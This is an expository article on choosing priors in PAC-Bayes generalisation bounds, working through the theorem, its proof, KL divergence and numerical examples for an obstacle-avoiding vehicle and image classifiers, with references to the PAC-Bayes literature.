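# Choosing a prior over policies in PAC-Bayes bounds

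## What a PAC-Bayes bound says about a learned policy

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that limit the average error of a rule, learned from examples, on new cases. With high probability, this error is no larger than the rule's average error on the examples plus a margin. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior, a probability distribution over the candidate rules that must be fixed before anyone looks at the examples. The margin is small if the prior is well placed, but can otherwise be so large that the guarantee is useless.

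### Policies, risk and the generalisation gap

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A spam filter is a simple policy that gives each e-mail one of two labels. A robot's controller is a more complex policy. For example, the controller in *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) guides a small ground vehicle across fields of obstacles using a depth sensor.

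Suppose an engineer has simulations of n obstacle fields, or environments, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution as the fields a vehicle will meet later. The engineer runs a policy through each field and records a loss of 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 if it gets across, though any loss between 0 and 1 would do. The same setup applies to an assistant that answers n independent prompts, with a prompt in place of the field and a grade for the answer in place of the collision.

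The risk R(π) of a policy π is its average loss over the distribution of fields. The empirical risk r(π) is its average loss on the n fields in the certification sample. The generalisation gap is R(π) − r(π). A policy that collides in 100 of 1,000 simulated fields has an empirical risk of 10%. We cannot compute its risk R(π) because we cannot list all the fields the vehicle will face.

The fields have to be independent of one another, but moments within a single run can be dependent. Each depth reading can depend on the last steering command because the whole run counts as one observation. This argument doesn't cover a learner that trains on one long stream of experience. For that case, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* that also depends on the mixing time, roughly how long an earlier state continues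 to affect the process.

If the engineer picked the policy before seeing any of the n fields, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 1,000 fields and δ = 0.05, that is 3.9 percentage points. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) explains that this guarantee does not carry over to a learned policy, because a learned policy is a function of the data. An engineer who tries many policies and keeps the one with the fewest collisions has selected partly for skill and partly for luck on those fields.

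The oldest remedy is the union bound. With M candidate policies, the chance that at least one has a badly misleading record is at most the sum of the M separate chances, and the margin grows to √(ln(M/δ) / 2n). An earlier version of the same tutorial, Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), gives two examples. In the first, the best of 100 classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 test cases, so its risk is at most 32.2% with 95% confidence. The second uses 10,000 images and a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks, and the margin comes to about 5.9, or 590% (the tutorial prints 13.58, but the formula gives the lower figure). This bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%.

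The union bound treats all M policies alike, and it fails when the policies form a continuum, as they do when a network's weights can be any real numbers. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln M with a quantity that can be small even for an infinite set of policies. Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) describes them as a continuous version of the union bound.

### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

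The engineer starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over policies that does not depend on the certification sample. After seeing the sample, the learner outputs a posterior Q, another distribution over the same policies. When the policies are neural networks, Majumdar and colleagues use Gaussian distributions over the weights, and learning adjusts the centre and spread. R(Q) and r(Q) are the risk and the empirical risk averaged over policies drawn from Q.

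The bound measures how far Q has moved from P by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each policy, take the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior to its prior probability, then average these logarithms with the posterior probabilities as weights:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(π) ln( Q(π) / P(π) )

Policy A keeps far from every obstacle, B keeps a moderate distance, and C passes close. The engineer expected A to do best, but C did best on the data.

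| Policy | Prior P | Posterior Q | Q × ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.110 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.664 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.375 |

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q in the example changes it to 1.197. If Q gives any weight to a policy that has zero probability under P, the divergence is infinite.

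### The bound

For losses between 0 and 1, a prior P that does not depend on the sample, and at least eight independent cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once:

R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

The probability is over the draw of the sample. If many engineers each collected their own 1,000 fields, on average at most a fraction δ of them would get a sample for which the inequality fails for some Q.

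With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) is 7.14. Adding the 1.375 from the table gives 8.52, which makes the margin 6.5 percentage points. So if policies drawn from Q collide in 10% of the sampled fields on average, the engineer can certify a collision rate of at most 16.5% on new fields. The margin would be 6.0 points even with Q = P, so in an example this small, most of the margin comes from the finite sample and little from the learning.

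Because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, it remains valid even if the learner looks at the data, searches through any number of distributions and chooses the one with the smallest bound. The same data can therefore be used for both training and certification, with no separate test set. The usual way to certify a learned rule is to keep some data out of training, typically 10 to 35 percent according to Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*

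Majumdar and colleagues trained their vehicle's policies by minimising this expression. They used 1,000 environments to obtain a guarantee that the vehicle would cross at least 87.9% of new fields without a collision. The guarantee for a drone was 88.6%, again from 1,000 simulated environments, and the real drone got through 18 of 20 courses in a netted flight area. Twenty flights are too few to test the guarantee closely, and their results also reflect differences between the simulator and reality, which the theorem does not cover.

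### Why it holds

The proof uses the gap g(π) = R(π) − r(π), which is random because r(π) depends on which fields were sampled. E_S is the average over all samples the engineer might have collected, E_P is the average over policies drawn from the prior, and E_Q is the average over policies drawn from the posterior.

**One fixed policy.** For a single policy fixed in advance, the gap is usually of the order of 1/√n, so 2n·g(π)² is usually a moderate number. Large values are rare enough that even the exponential has a modest average:

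E_S[ exp(2n·g(π)²) ] ≤ 2√n

This inequality follows from a slightly stronger one that Maurer proves for n ≥ 8 in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004). It is the only step that requires independent fields and a bounded loss.

**Averaging over the prior.** Since the inequality holds for every policy, it also holds on average over policies drawn from P. Swapping the order of the two averages gives

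E_S[ E_P[ exp(2n·g(π)²) ] ] ≤ 2√n

The inner average is now a non-negative number W for each sample, and its mean over samples is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So W ≤ 2√n/δ for the engineer's sample with probability at least 1 − δ.

**Changing from prior to posterior.** What remains is to turn a statement about averages under P into one about averages under Q. For any function f of the policy,

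E_P[ exp(f) ] ≥ E_Q[ exp(f − ln(Q/P)) ] ≥ exp( E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) )

The first inequality reweights each policy by P/Q, and dropping policies that have no weight under Q can only lower the total. The second is Jensen's inequality: the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Take logarithms and set f = 2n·g(π)². For every Q,

E_Q[ 2n·g(π)² ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln W ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

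The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so 2n·(R(Q) − r(Q))² is also at most the right-hand side. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound. Randomness enters the argument only through W, which does not depend on Q, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once when W is small.

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that swapping the average over samples with the average over the prior P relies on P being independent of the sample. If P changed from sample to sample, we could not hold a policy fixed, average over samples, and then average over P.

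A memorising learner shows what goes wrong when the prior is chosen after seeing the sample. Suppose every field has one safe side, left or right, and there are so many possible fields that none is likely to come up twice. Under the prior, a fair coin toss for each possible field decides which side the policy takes. Under the posterior, the policy takes the safe side in each of the 1,000 sampled fields and still follows a coin toss in the others. Its empirical risk is zero and its true risk is 50%. The prior probability of choosing the safe side in all 1,000 sampled fields is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so KL(Q‖P) = 1000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 and the bound is 59%, which is correct and fairly close to the true risk. If the engineer then falsely claims that the posterior was the prior all along, the KL divergence drops to zero and the formula gives a risk of at most 6%, even though the true risk is still 50%.

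Nothing in the argument ties the theorem to the square root. Maurer's stronger inequality leads to a bound that is tighter, especially when the empirical risk is near zero, and Majumdar and colleagues report their final guarantees in that form. Another common version is linear in the KL divergence. For a number λ > 0 fixed in advance,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

An advantage of the linear form is that its best posterior has an explicit formula. This posterior, called the Gibbs posterior, multiplies each policy's prior probability by exp(−λ·r(π)) and rescales the results to sum to one. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a small example with 500 cases and two predictors, one that never errs on the sample and one that errs half the time. The prior weighs them equally, so its average error is 25%. With λ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the Gibbs posterior puts nearly all its weight on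 the perfect predictor, and the bound is 6.2%. A prior with all its weight on a single predictor that errs 10% of the time has a lower average error before learning, but its bound is 15.5%, because the posterior must also put all its weight on that predictor.

### From 1997 to the present form

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. Guedj's survey (2019) traces the first PAC-Bayes inequalities to David McAllester, who developed their remarks. According to its abstract, McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) seeks to let an informative prior encode what one expects of the problem, with a guarantee that holds for every source of independent data, whether or not it matches those expectations. The earliest theorem covered finite and countable sets of rules, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended it to general sets.

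McAllester's margin had the same form as the modern one but larger constants. It used ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n/δ), with a denominator of 2n − 1. With 1,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and zero KL divergence, McAllester's margin is 11.9 percentage points and the modern one is 6.0. Most of the later tightening came from reducing these constants. Maurer reduced ln(2n) to ln(2√n), an improvement he calls "not spectacular". Still, at n = 10,000 it lowers the failure probability of the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

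Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, extended the theory with bounds that have a free parameter like λ above and with priors tilted towards low-risk policies. Alquier complains that other researchers largely ignored these techniques and later rediscovered some of them under another name. The theory drew wider interest in 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for practical neural networks.

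### A prior that nobody has to believe

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule then determines the posterior. The conclusions depend on the prior, so misplaced confidence in it can produce a "95% credible" range that contains the truth much less often than 95% of the time.

The PAC-Bayes prior P "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs", as van Erven puts it, and the proof does not require P to be a sensible guess. The learner need not use P either. Rivasplata and colleagues call it an analytical device, and the posterior can be any distribution, whether or not Bayes' rule would produce it. McLatchie (2025), in *Prior choice in PAC Bayes*, treats the prior simply as a tool for tightening the bound.

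A poor prior therefore loosens the bound without making it false. If the engineer had been almost certain that policy C was hopeless, and had given it a prior probability of one in a million and split the rest equally between A and B, the posterior from the table would have a KL divergence of 10.55 instead of 1.375. The margin would rise from 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points, but the certificate would be as reliable as before, even though the engineer was badly wrong about C. If the prior had given C no weight at all, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would be true but useless.

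The bound's validity depends on choosing the prior before seeing the certification sample. An engineer who computes the bound under ten priors and reports the smallest result has used the sample to choose the prior. If all ten were fixed beforehand, the engineer can correct for this by computing each bound with failure probability δ/10, which adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the numerator. In the example, this raises the margin from 6.5 to 7.4 points. The engineer can base the prior on any information other than the certification sample, including physical intuition, records from other robots, or a portion of the data excluded from the empirical risk.

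### Randomness over policies and randomness within one

The guarantee concerns R(Q), an average over policies. The matching procedure, described by Rivasplata and colleagues, is to draw a fresh policy from Q for each new case. An engineer would more likely draw one policy and keep using it, and that policy could be bad even if the average is good. A variant in Alquier's tutorial covers this situation. It replaces KL(Q‖P) in the linear bound with ln(Q(π)/P(π)) for the policy drawn, and the probability 1 − δ is then over the sample and the draw together.

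A single policy can also behave randomly, which is a separate matter. A language model with fixed weights is one policy, even if it samples its words and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Likewise, wind and sensor noise make a vehicle's run unpredictable even when its controller stays the same. Majumdar and colleagues handle such noise by splitting the uncertain quantities into an internal part, the policy's parameters, and an external part, the disturbances. The designer chooses the prior and the posterior over the parameters. The disturbances have the same distribution under both, so they add nothing to the KL divergence. For the language model, one can treat the random seed as part of the test case and proceed as before.

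A prior and posterior over policies can produce the same behaviour and still give very different bounds. Suppose one policy always passes obstacles on the left, another always passes on the right, and a third tosses a coin at the start of each field to choose a side. Let the prior put all its weight on the coin-tosser, and let the posterior be an even mixture of the other two. If a policy is drawn afresh for every field, the vehicle goes left half the time under either distribution. But KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the posterior's weight lies on policies that the prior excludes. The KL penalty that developers apply when they train language models on human preferences is a different quantity, since it compares the answers of two single policies rather than two distributions over policies.

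## How the prior's weight on good policies sets the gap

Any prior fixed before the certification sample gives a valid bound, but the bound is small only if the prior assigns enough probability to policies that do well. This is easiest to see when the policies can be listed, as finite computer programs can.

### Dividing the failure probability among policies

The union bound gives each of M policies an equal share, δ/M, of the failure probability. Equal shares are impossible on an infinite list, but the engineer can give each policy π the share δ·P(π), where P is the prior. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of π exceeds √(ln(1/(δ·P(π))) / 2n) with probability at most δ·P(π). The prior probabilities add up to one, so the shares add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy on the list therefore satisfies

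R(π) ≤ r(π) + √( (ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Wilson (2025) gives an elementary proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. If M policies are equally likely under the prior, ln(1/P(π)) equals ln M and the formula reduces to the ordinary union bound.

The table shows the bound for n = 1,000 fields and δ = 0.05. It also shows the number of fields needed to reduce the margin to 5 percentage points, and a tighter bound for policies that never collide in the sample.

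| Prior probability P(π) | ln(1/P(π)) | Margin, in points | Fields needed for a 5-point margin | Highest risk if the policy had no collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 1,100 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 9.2 | 3,400 | 1.7% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | 19.0 | 14,500 | 7.0% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 59.0 | 139,000 | 50.1% |
| 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 2,079 | 102.0 | 416,000 | 87.5% |

The bound depends on the logarithm of the prior probability, so moderate misjudgements widen the margin only slightly. If an engineer gives the eventual winner a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten, the margin grows by about four points. But a probability that is exponentially small in the number of fields can make the bound vacuous. At 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, the margin exceeds 100 points.

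The engineer can't avoid this by making every policy likely, because the prior probabilities must sum to one. At most ten policies can have a prior probability of 0.1 or more, and at most a million can have 10⁻⁶ or more. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* also notes that the larger the set of policies, the more thinly the prior has to spread.

### Policies with few or no errors

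The last column of the table rests on a simpler argument than Hoeffding's inequality. A policy with a risk of ε or more gets through n independent fields without a collision with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the policy's share, δ·P(π), and solving for ε gives, for every policy with zero empirical risk,

R(π) ≤ 1 − (δ·P(π))^(1/n) ≤ (ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The right-hand side shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With ten times as many fields, it falls to a tenth of its value, while the square-root margin falls only to about a third.

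Policies with a few collisions get part of this benefit. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives an inequality that is never looser than Hoeffding's and is much tighter near zero. Writing L for ln(1/P(π)) + ln(1/δ), a simplified version of it is

R(π) ≤ r(π) + √( 2·r(π)·L / n ) + 2L/n

For a policy with a prior probability of 10⁻⁶ that collides in 1% of the 1,000 sampled fields, this gives a margin of 5.2 points. Solving the original inequality numerically gives 3.0 points, compared with 9.2 from the table. The prior probability a good policy needs therefore depends partly on which bound the engineer uses.

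### From one policy to a target set

A task rarely has just one right policy. Suppose a small network steers a vehicle. It has 100 hidden units with ten weights each, and each of the 1,000 weights is either +1 or −1. Under a uniform prior, every setting of the weights has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. If no two units have the same weights, 100! settings, or about 10¹⁵⁸, steer the vehicle in exactly the same way.

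Let G be the target set, meaning the policies that are good enough to count as correct, and let P(G) be its total prior probability. Define the restricted prior P_G by dropping every policy outside G and dividing the remaining probabilities by P(G). For every policy in G, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 1/P(G). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so

KL(P_G‖P) = ln(1/P(G))

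Any other posterior Q that stays inside G has a larger divergence, because KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(G)) + KL(Q‖P_G). The quantity ln(1/P(G)) is therefore the lowest possible cost of reaching the target, and the PAC-Bayes bound for the restricted prior is

R(P_G) ≤ r(P_G) + √( (ln(1/P(G)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

In the network example, the penalty falls from 693 for one setting to 329 for the whole set, and the margin falls from 59 to 41 points. The margin would fall slightly further if the PAC-Bayes bound did not have ln(2√n/δ) where the bound for listed policies has ln(1/δ). Because of this difference, a set gives a smaller margin than a single policy only if it is more than 2√n times as probable under the prior, or about 63 times here.

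Wilson explains the saving in bits. Identifying one policy π takes log₂(1/P(π)) bits. If any member of the target set will do, the choice among them could encode an unrelated message, so the bits used for that choice do not count toward the total.

The memorising learner from the previous section also outputs a restricted prior, with P(G) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The version of the bound that is tight near zero bounds its risk at 50.4%, close to the true risk of 50%. So a large KL divergence can accurately reflect how little a learner has learned.

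When the weights can be any real numbers, a smooth prior gives each individual network probability zero, and only regions have a finite cost. Alquier works this out for Gaussians. If the prior has mean zero and standard deviation σ for each of d weights, and the posterior has mean m and standard deviation s, then

KL = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 )

The second term depends on how precisely the learner has to set the weights. If the network still works when each weight varies with a standard deviation of σ/2, this term is 0.32 per weight. If it works only when the standard deviation is at most σ/10, the term is 1.81 per weight, because the region of good networks is much smaller.

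With a Gaussian prior, the first term grows with the square of the distance between the prior's centre and the posterior's. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* replaces the Gaussian with a Student distribution, which has heavier tails, and the term then grows with the logarithm of that distance. An engineer who is unsure where the good networks lie can therefore use a heavier-tailed prior to limit how much a badly placed centre loosens the bound.

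### Closeness to the posterior and closeness to the truth

The KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound measures how far the prior is from the posterior that the learner produced. The right policy does not appear in the formula, so a prior close to the truth does not by itself make the bound small, although people often say it does.

Suppose the prior puts all its weight on a policy that drives straight ahead and collides in 60% of fields. The posterior must then equal the prior, so the KL divergence is zero, and with 1,000 fields the margin is only 6 percentage points. The generalisation gap is small, but the certified bound on the collision rate is 66% and the vehicle is useless. If the prior instead concentrates on an excellent policy but the learner returns a posterior far from it, the KL divergence is large, and the prior's weight on a good policy does not tighten the bound.

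Closeness to the truth matters when the learner makes use of the prior, as the Gibbs posterior does. Write Q_λ for the Gibbs posterior with parameter λ, which minimises r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. Averaging the linear bound over samples, and then replacing Q_λ by any Q fixed in advance, gives

E_S[R(Q_λ)] ≤ E_S[ r(Q_λ) + KL(Q_λ‖P)/λ ] + λ/(8n) ≤ E_S[ r(Q) ] + KL(Q‖P)/λ + λ/(8n)

Since Q does not depend on the sample, the average of r(Q) over samples is the true risk R(Q). This holds for every Q, so

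E_S[R(Q_λ)] ≤ min over Q of { R(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ + λ/(8n) }

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because only an oracle who knew the true risks could compute the right-hand side. Olivier Catoni proved the first PAC-Bayes results of this kind. An engineer with a certificate of 12% cannot tell from it whether more data would improve it or whether 12% is the best these policies can do. An oracle inequality addresses this by bounding how far the learner falls short of the best available policy.

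Now let Q put all its weight on a target policy π*. The KL divergence becomes ln(1/P(π*)), and with the best choice of λ, which is √(8n·ln(1/P(π*))),

E_S[R(Q_λ)] ≤ R(π*) + √( ln(1/P(π*)) / 2n )

If the target policy collides in 2% of fields and the engineer has 1,000 fields, the learned policy's expected collision rate is at most 5.4% when the target's prior probability is 0.1, 10.3% when it is 10⁻⁶, and 60.9% when it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For the restricted prior P_G instead of a single policy, the bound uses R(P_G) in place of R(π*) and ln(1/P(G)) in place of ln(1/P(π*)).

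The engineer has to choose λ without knowing the target's prior probability, but a rough guess is enough. If the guess for ln(1/P(π*)) is too high or too low by a factor of four, the excess over R(π*) grows by only 25%. Alquier also proves a version that holds with probability 1 − δ instead of on average. Its constants are worse, so for a prior probability of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 fields and δ = 0.05, the excess is 18.7 points instead of 8.3.

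If the target policy never collides, the faster rate applies again. With λ = n/2, the expected risk is at most 4·ln(1/P(π*))/n. For 10,000 fields and a prior probability of 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.55%, compared with 2.6% from the square-root formula. A similar rate holds for a target that makes errors, if policies nearly as good as the target have different outcomes from it on only a few fields.

The oracle inequality applies to the Gibbs posterior, but a network trained by ordinary gradient descent may never find the target policy, however probable it is under the prior. The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so the learner may still do well when the target policy has low prior probability.

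### Why the average quality of the prior is a poor guide

For the linear bound, substituting the Gibbs posterior gives the smallest certificate that any posterior can achieve:

c = −(1/λ)·ln E_P[ exp(−λ·r(π)) ] + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ

Only the first term involves the prior. To compute it, all we need to know about policies drawn from the prior is how their empirical risk is distributed.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the same is true of every bound that depends on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, measured by KL or a divergence of the same general type. Most published PAC-Bayes bounds have this form. The reason is that the best posterior gives all policies with the same empirical risk the same ratio of posterior to prior probability. Equalising these ratios leaves the average empirical risk unchanged and cannot increase the divergence.

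The number of weights in a network affects the best certificate only through the distribution of empirical risk under the prior. A network with a thousand weights and one with a billion get the same best certificate if their priors produce the same distribution. Likewise, if a prior produces the same distribution of empirical risk on real labels as on random ones, the best certificate is the same for both, even though there is nothing to learn from random labels. A useful prior therefore has to make low empirical risk more likely on real labels than on random ones.

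A companion theorem shows that if, for every level x, one prior gives at least as much probability as another to policies with empirical risk at most x, then the first prior's best certificate is at least as good as the second's. Many pairs of priors cannot be ranked this way, and ranking them by average risk instead can give the wrong order.

The previous section compared two priors. One puts equal weight on a perfect predictor and a coin-flipper, and the other puts all its weight on a predictor with 10% error. The table splits their certificates into parts, for 500 cases, λ = 100 and δ = 0.05, to show how the prior's weight on good policies sets the gap.

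| | Even prior: 0% and 50% error | Prior fixed on 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Average empirical risk under the prior | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| −(1/λ)·ln E_P[exp(−λ·r)] | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| λ/(8n) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| ln(1/δ)/λ | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Best certificate | 0.062 | 0.155 |

For the even prior, the average inside the logarithm is ½·e⁰ + ½·e⁻⁵⁰, which is almost exactly ½. The first term is then ln 2 divided by 100, or about 0.007, which is the amount that restricting the prior to the perfect predictor adds to the certificate. For the fixed prior, the full 10% error stays in the certificate, and no other value of λ would bring the total below 15.4%.

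Only the prior's low-risk tail matters, because the bound weights each predictor by exp(−λ·r). At λ = 100, a predictor with 50% error contributes e⁻⁵⁰ as much per unit of prior probability as a perfect one. Changing its error from 50% to 100% would double the even prior's average risk to 50% and leave the certificate at 0.062. Reducing the perfect predictor's probability raises the certificate slowly, to 0.101 when the probability is 1%. The advantage over the prior whose predictors all have 10% error disappears only when that probability falls to about 1 in 22,000, which brings the average error to 49.998%.

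### How much probability the good policies need

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also turn the question around and ask what a prior must look like for the linear bound to certify a risk of c. For any α between 0 and 1, the prior has to give a probability of at least

α·exp(−2c²n)/δ

to policies with empirical risk at most c/(1 − α). No prior can achieve a certificate below √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is 3.9% for 1,000 fields and δ = 0.05.

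With α = ½, to certify a collision rate of 10%, the engineer's prior must give a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁸ to policies that collide in no more than 20% of the sampled fields. To certify 5%, it must give a probability of at least 6.7% to policies that collide in no more than 10% of the fields. The required probability rises very quickly as the certified rate approaches the 3.9% floor.

These conditions are necessary, and the paper leaves sufficient ones for later work. It follows from the restricted prior that a prior certifies c if it gives a probability of exp(−2c²n)/δ to policies with zero empirical risk and the engineer has fixed λ at 4cn. This probability is the same as in the necessary condition, but without the factor α, so the necessary condition is close to the best possible for policies that fit the sample perfectly.

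The paper applies the theorem to MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. For a certificate of 1.5% error with δ = 0.035, the prior must give a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. A predictor that guesses each image at random has a far smaller chance of doing so well, less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper also considers a hypothetical prior that already sorts the images perfectly into 20 groups and only has to guess each group's digit. It gets every image right with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, which is still far too low.

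However, this conclusion depends heavily on the linear bound. If the grouping prior does give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to predictors with no training errors, the complexity penalty is ln(10²⁰), about 46, and Maurer's 2004 bound, which is tight when training error is near zero, certifies an error of 0.09%. Even with 400 groups and a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, it certifies about 1.5%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would loosen the requirement. For learners with almost no training error, they appear to loosen it by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The theorem itself still applies, because Maurer's bound belongs to the class it covers and so also depends only on the distribution of empirical risk under the prior.

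Bounds based on Bernstein's inequality fall outside that class because they also use the variance of the losses. A family of bounds derived from betting on coin tosses falls outside it too, because it does not reduce the losses to averages. With either kind, two priors with the same distribution of empirical risk can lead to different certificates. The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose any posterior. If the posterior has to be Gaussian, as it is in most methods for neural networks, the certificate also depends on how good networks are arranged in weight space.

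Strictly, the results are compatible with the view that the prior is merely a numerical intermediary, though the authors think they conflict. The bound is valid whatever anyone believes, but someone who expects it to be small must have some reason to think that the prior favours good policies. Such a reason can be hard to find for deep networks. In very wide and very deep fully connected networks with suitably scaled Gaussian random weights, the output hardly depends on the input, so almost none of the networks drawn from this prior will classify images well.

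### Measuring the prior's volume of good policies

The results so far mostly concern averages over a posterior. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, studies a single policy drawn from the Gibbs posterior, which is closer to what an engineer would deploy. The bound for that policy improves with the total prior probability of all policies whose empirical risk is similar or lower. In the simplest case, let G₀ be the set of policies with zero empirical risk. If the drawn policy belongs to it, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw

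R(π) ≤ ( ln(1/P(G₀)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Policies that nobody has drawn can improve the guarantee for the one in use, because the Gibbs posterior rarely draws a policy that fits the data by chance when a large set of others fits equally well. For M equally likely policies, K of which fit perfectly, the penalty in the bound is ln(M/K) instead of ln M. The bound holds for every λ, including values far larger than n. Earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior were mostly vacuous at such large values because they grew with λ regardless of the data.

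If 1,000 labels are set by coin tosses, a policy chosen in advance matches them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The set of policies that match them therefore has an average prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ too. Training a large network may still find such a policy.

This gives some support to the belief that "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights do little harm, generalise well. Critics point out that a change of coordinates can make a flat region look sharp without altering any network's behaviour. Maurer replies that the prior must change coordinates too, which leaves the region's probability the same. The argument concerns the total volume of good policies and doesn't support claims about an individual solution. It also doesn't explain why plain gradient descent, which does not sample from a Gibbs posterior, finds networks that generalise.

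Maurer gives a rough estimate for a data set like MNIST. With 10,000 examples and a test error of about 1%, the networks with a training error below 0.1% would need a prior probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The bound is plausible because the required probability is so small. But nobody could check the figure by drawing networks from the prior and counting the good ones, because finding the first would take more than 10⁴³ draws.

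Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found a way round the counting problem. They increase λ gradually from zero, so that the Gibbs posterior starts at the prior and moves towards policies with low empirical risk, and record the average empirical risk along the way. The KL divergence is an area under this curve:

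KL(Q_λ‖P) = ∫₀^λ ( r(Q_γ) − r(Q_λ) ) dγ

With the even prior over two predictors, the average risk starts at 25% and falls quickly, and the area under the risk curve approaches ln 2 as λ grows. If the perfect predictor had a prior probability of only 1%, the average risk would start near 50% and stay high until λ reached about 9, and the area would approach ln 100. We can therefore recognize a large target set by an early fall in training error, at values of λ where the learner still fits the data poorly.

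Maurer and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained networks by gradient descent with added noise, which approximates the Gibbs posterior. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, or animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, using 8,000 training examples with either true or random labels. With the true MNIST labels, training error fell from 50% to 17% by λ = 500. With random labels, it eventually fell to about 10% or less, but the larger area under the curve kept the bound above 50%.

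However, the reported bounds are not guarantees, because the noisy training only approximates the Gibbs posterior and a rigorous correction would need training steps too small to be practical. Maurer and colleagues instead rescale the area so that the bound for random labels is at least 50%, as it should be, and apply the same factor to the true labels. The random-label result therefore partly follows from the rescaling. The true-label results are more informative. Those rescaled bounds stayed above the test error in every case they tried, and were often close to it. On the full ten-digit task the bounds were looser, at 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4% and 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%.

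## The best prior for a given learner, and learning it from part of the data

A learner returns different posteriors for different samples, but the engineer has to fix a single prior in advance. In 2003, John Langford and Avrim Blum asked which prior makes the bound smallest on average. It is the average of the learner's posteriors across samples.

### The oracle prior

Fix a learner and write Q(S) for the posterior it returns on the sample S. Averaging over all the samples it might have received gives

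P* = E_S[Q(S)]

In *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) call P* the oracle prior because only someone who knew the distribution of cases could compute it. It is still a valid prior, since it depends on that distribution and not on the sample the engineer draws.

To see why no other prior does better, take any prior P and split the logarithm in the KL divergence at P*:

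ln( Q(S)/P ) = ln( Q(S)/P* ) + ln( P*/P )

Now average over policies drawn from Q(S), and then over samples. The last term doesn't involve the sample, and a policy drawn from Q(S) for a random S has the distribution P*, so this term averages to KL(P*‖P). Writing W for the policy drawn,

E_S[ KL(Q(S)‖P) ] = I(W;S) + KL(P*‖P)

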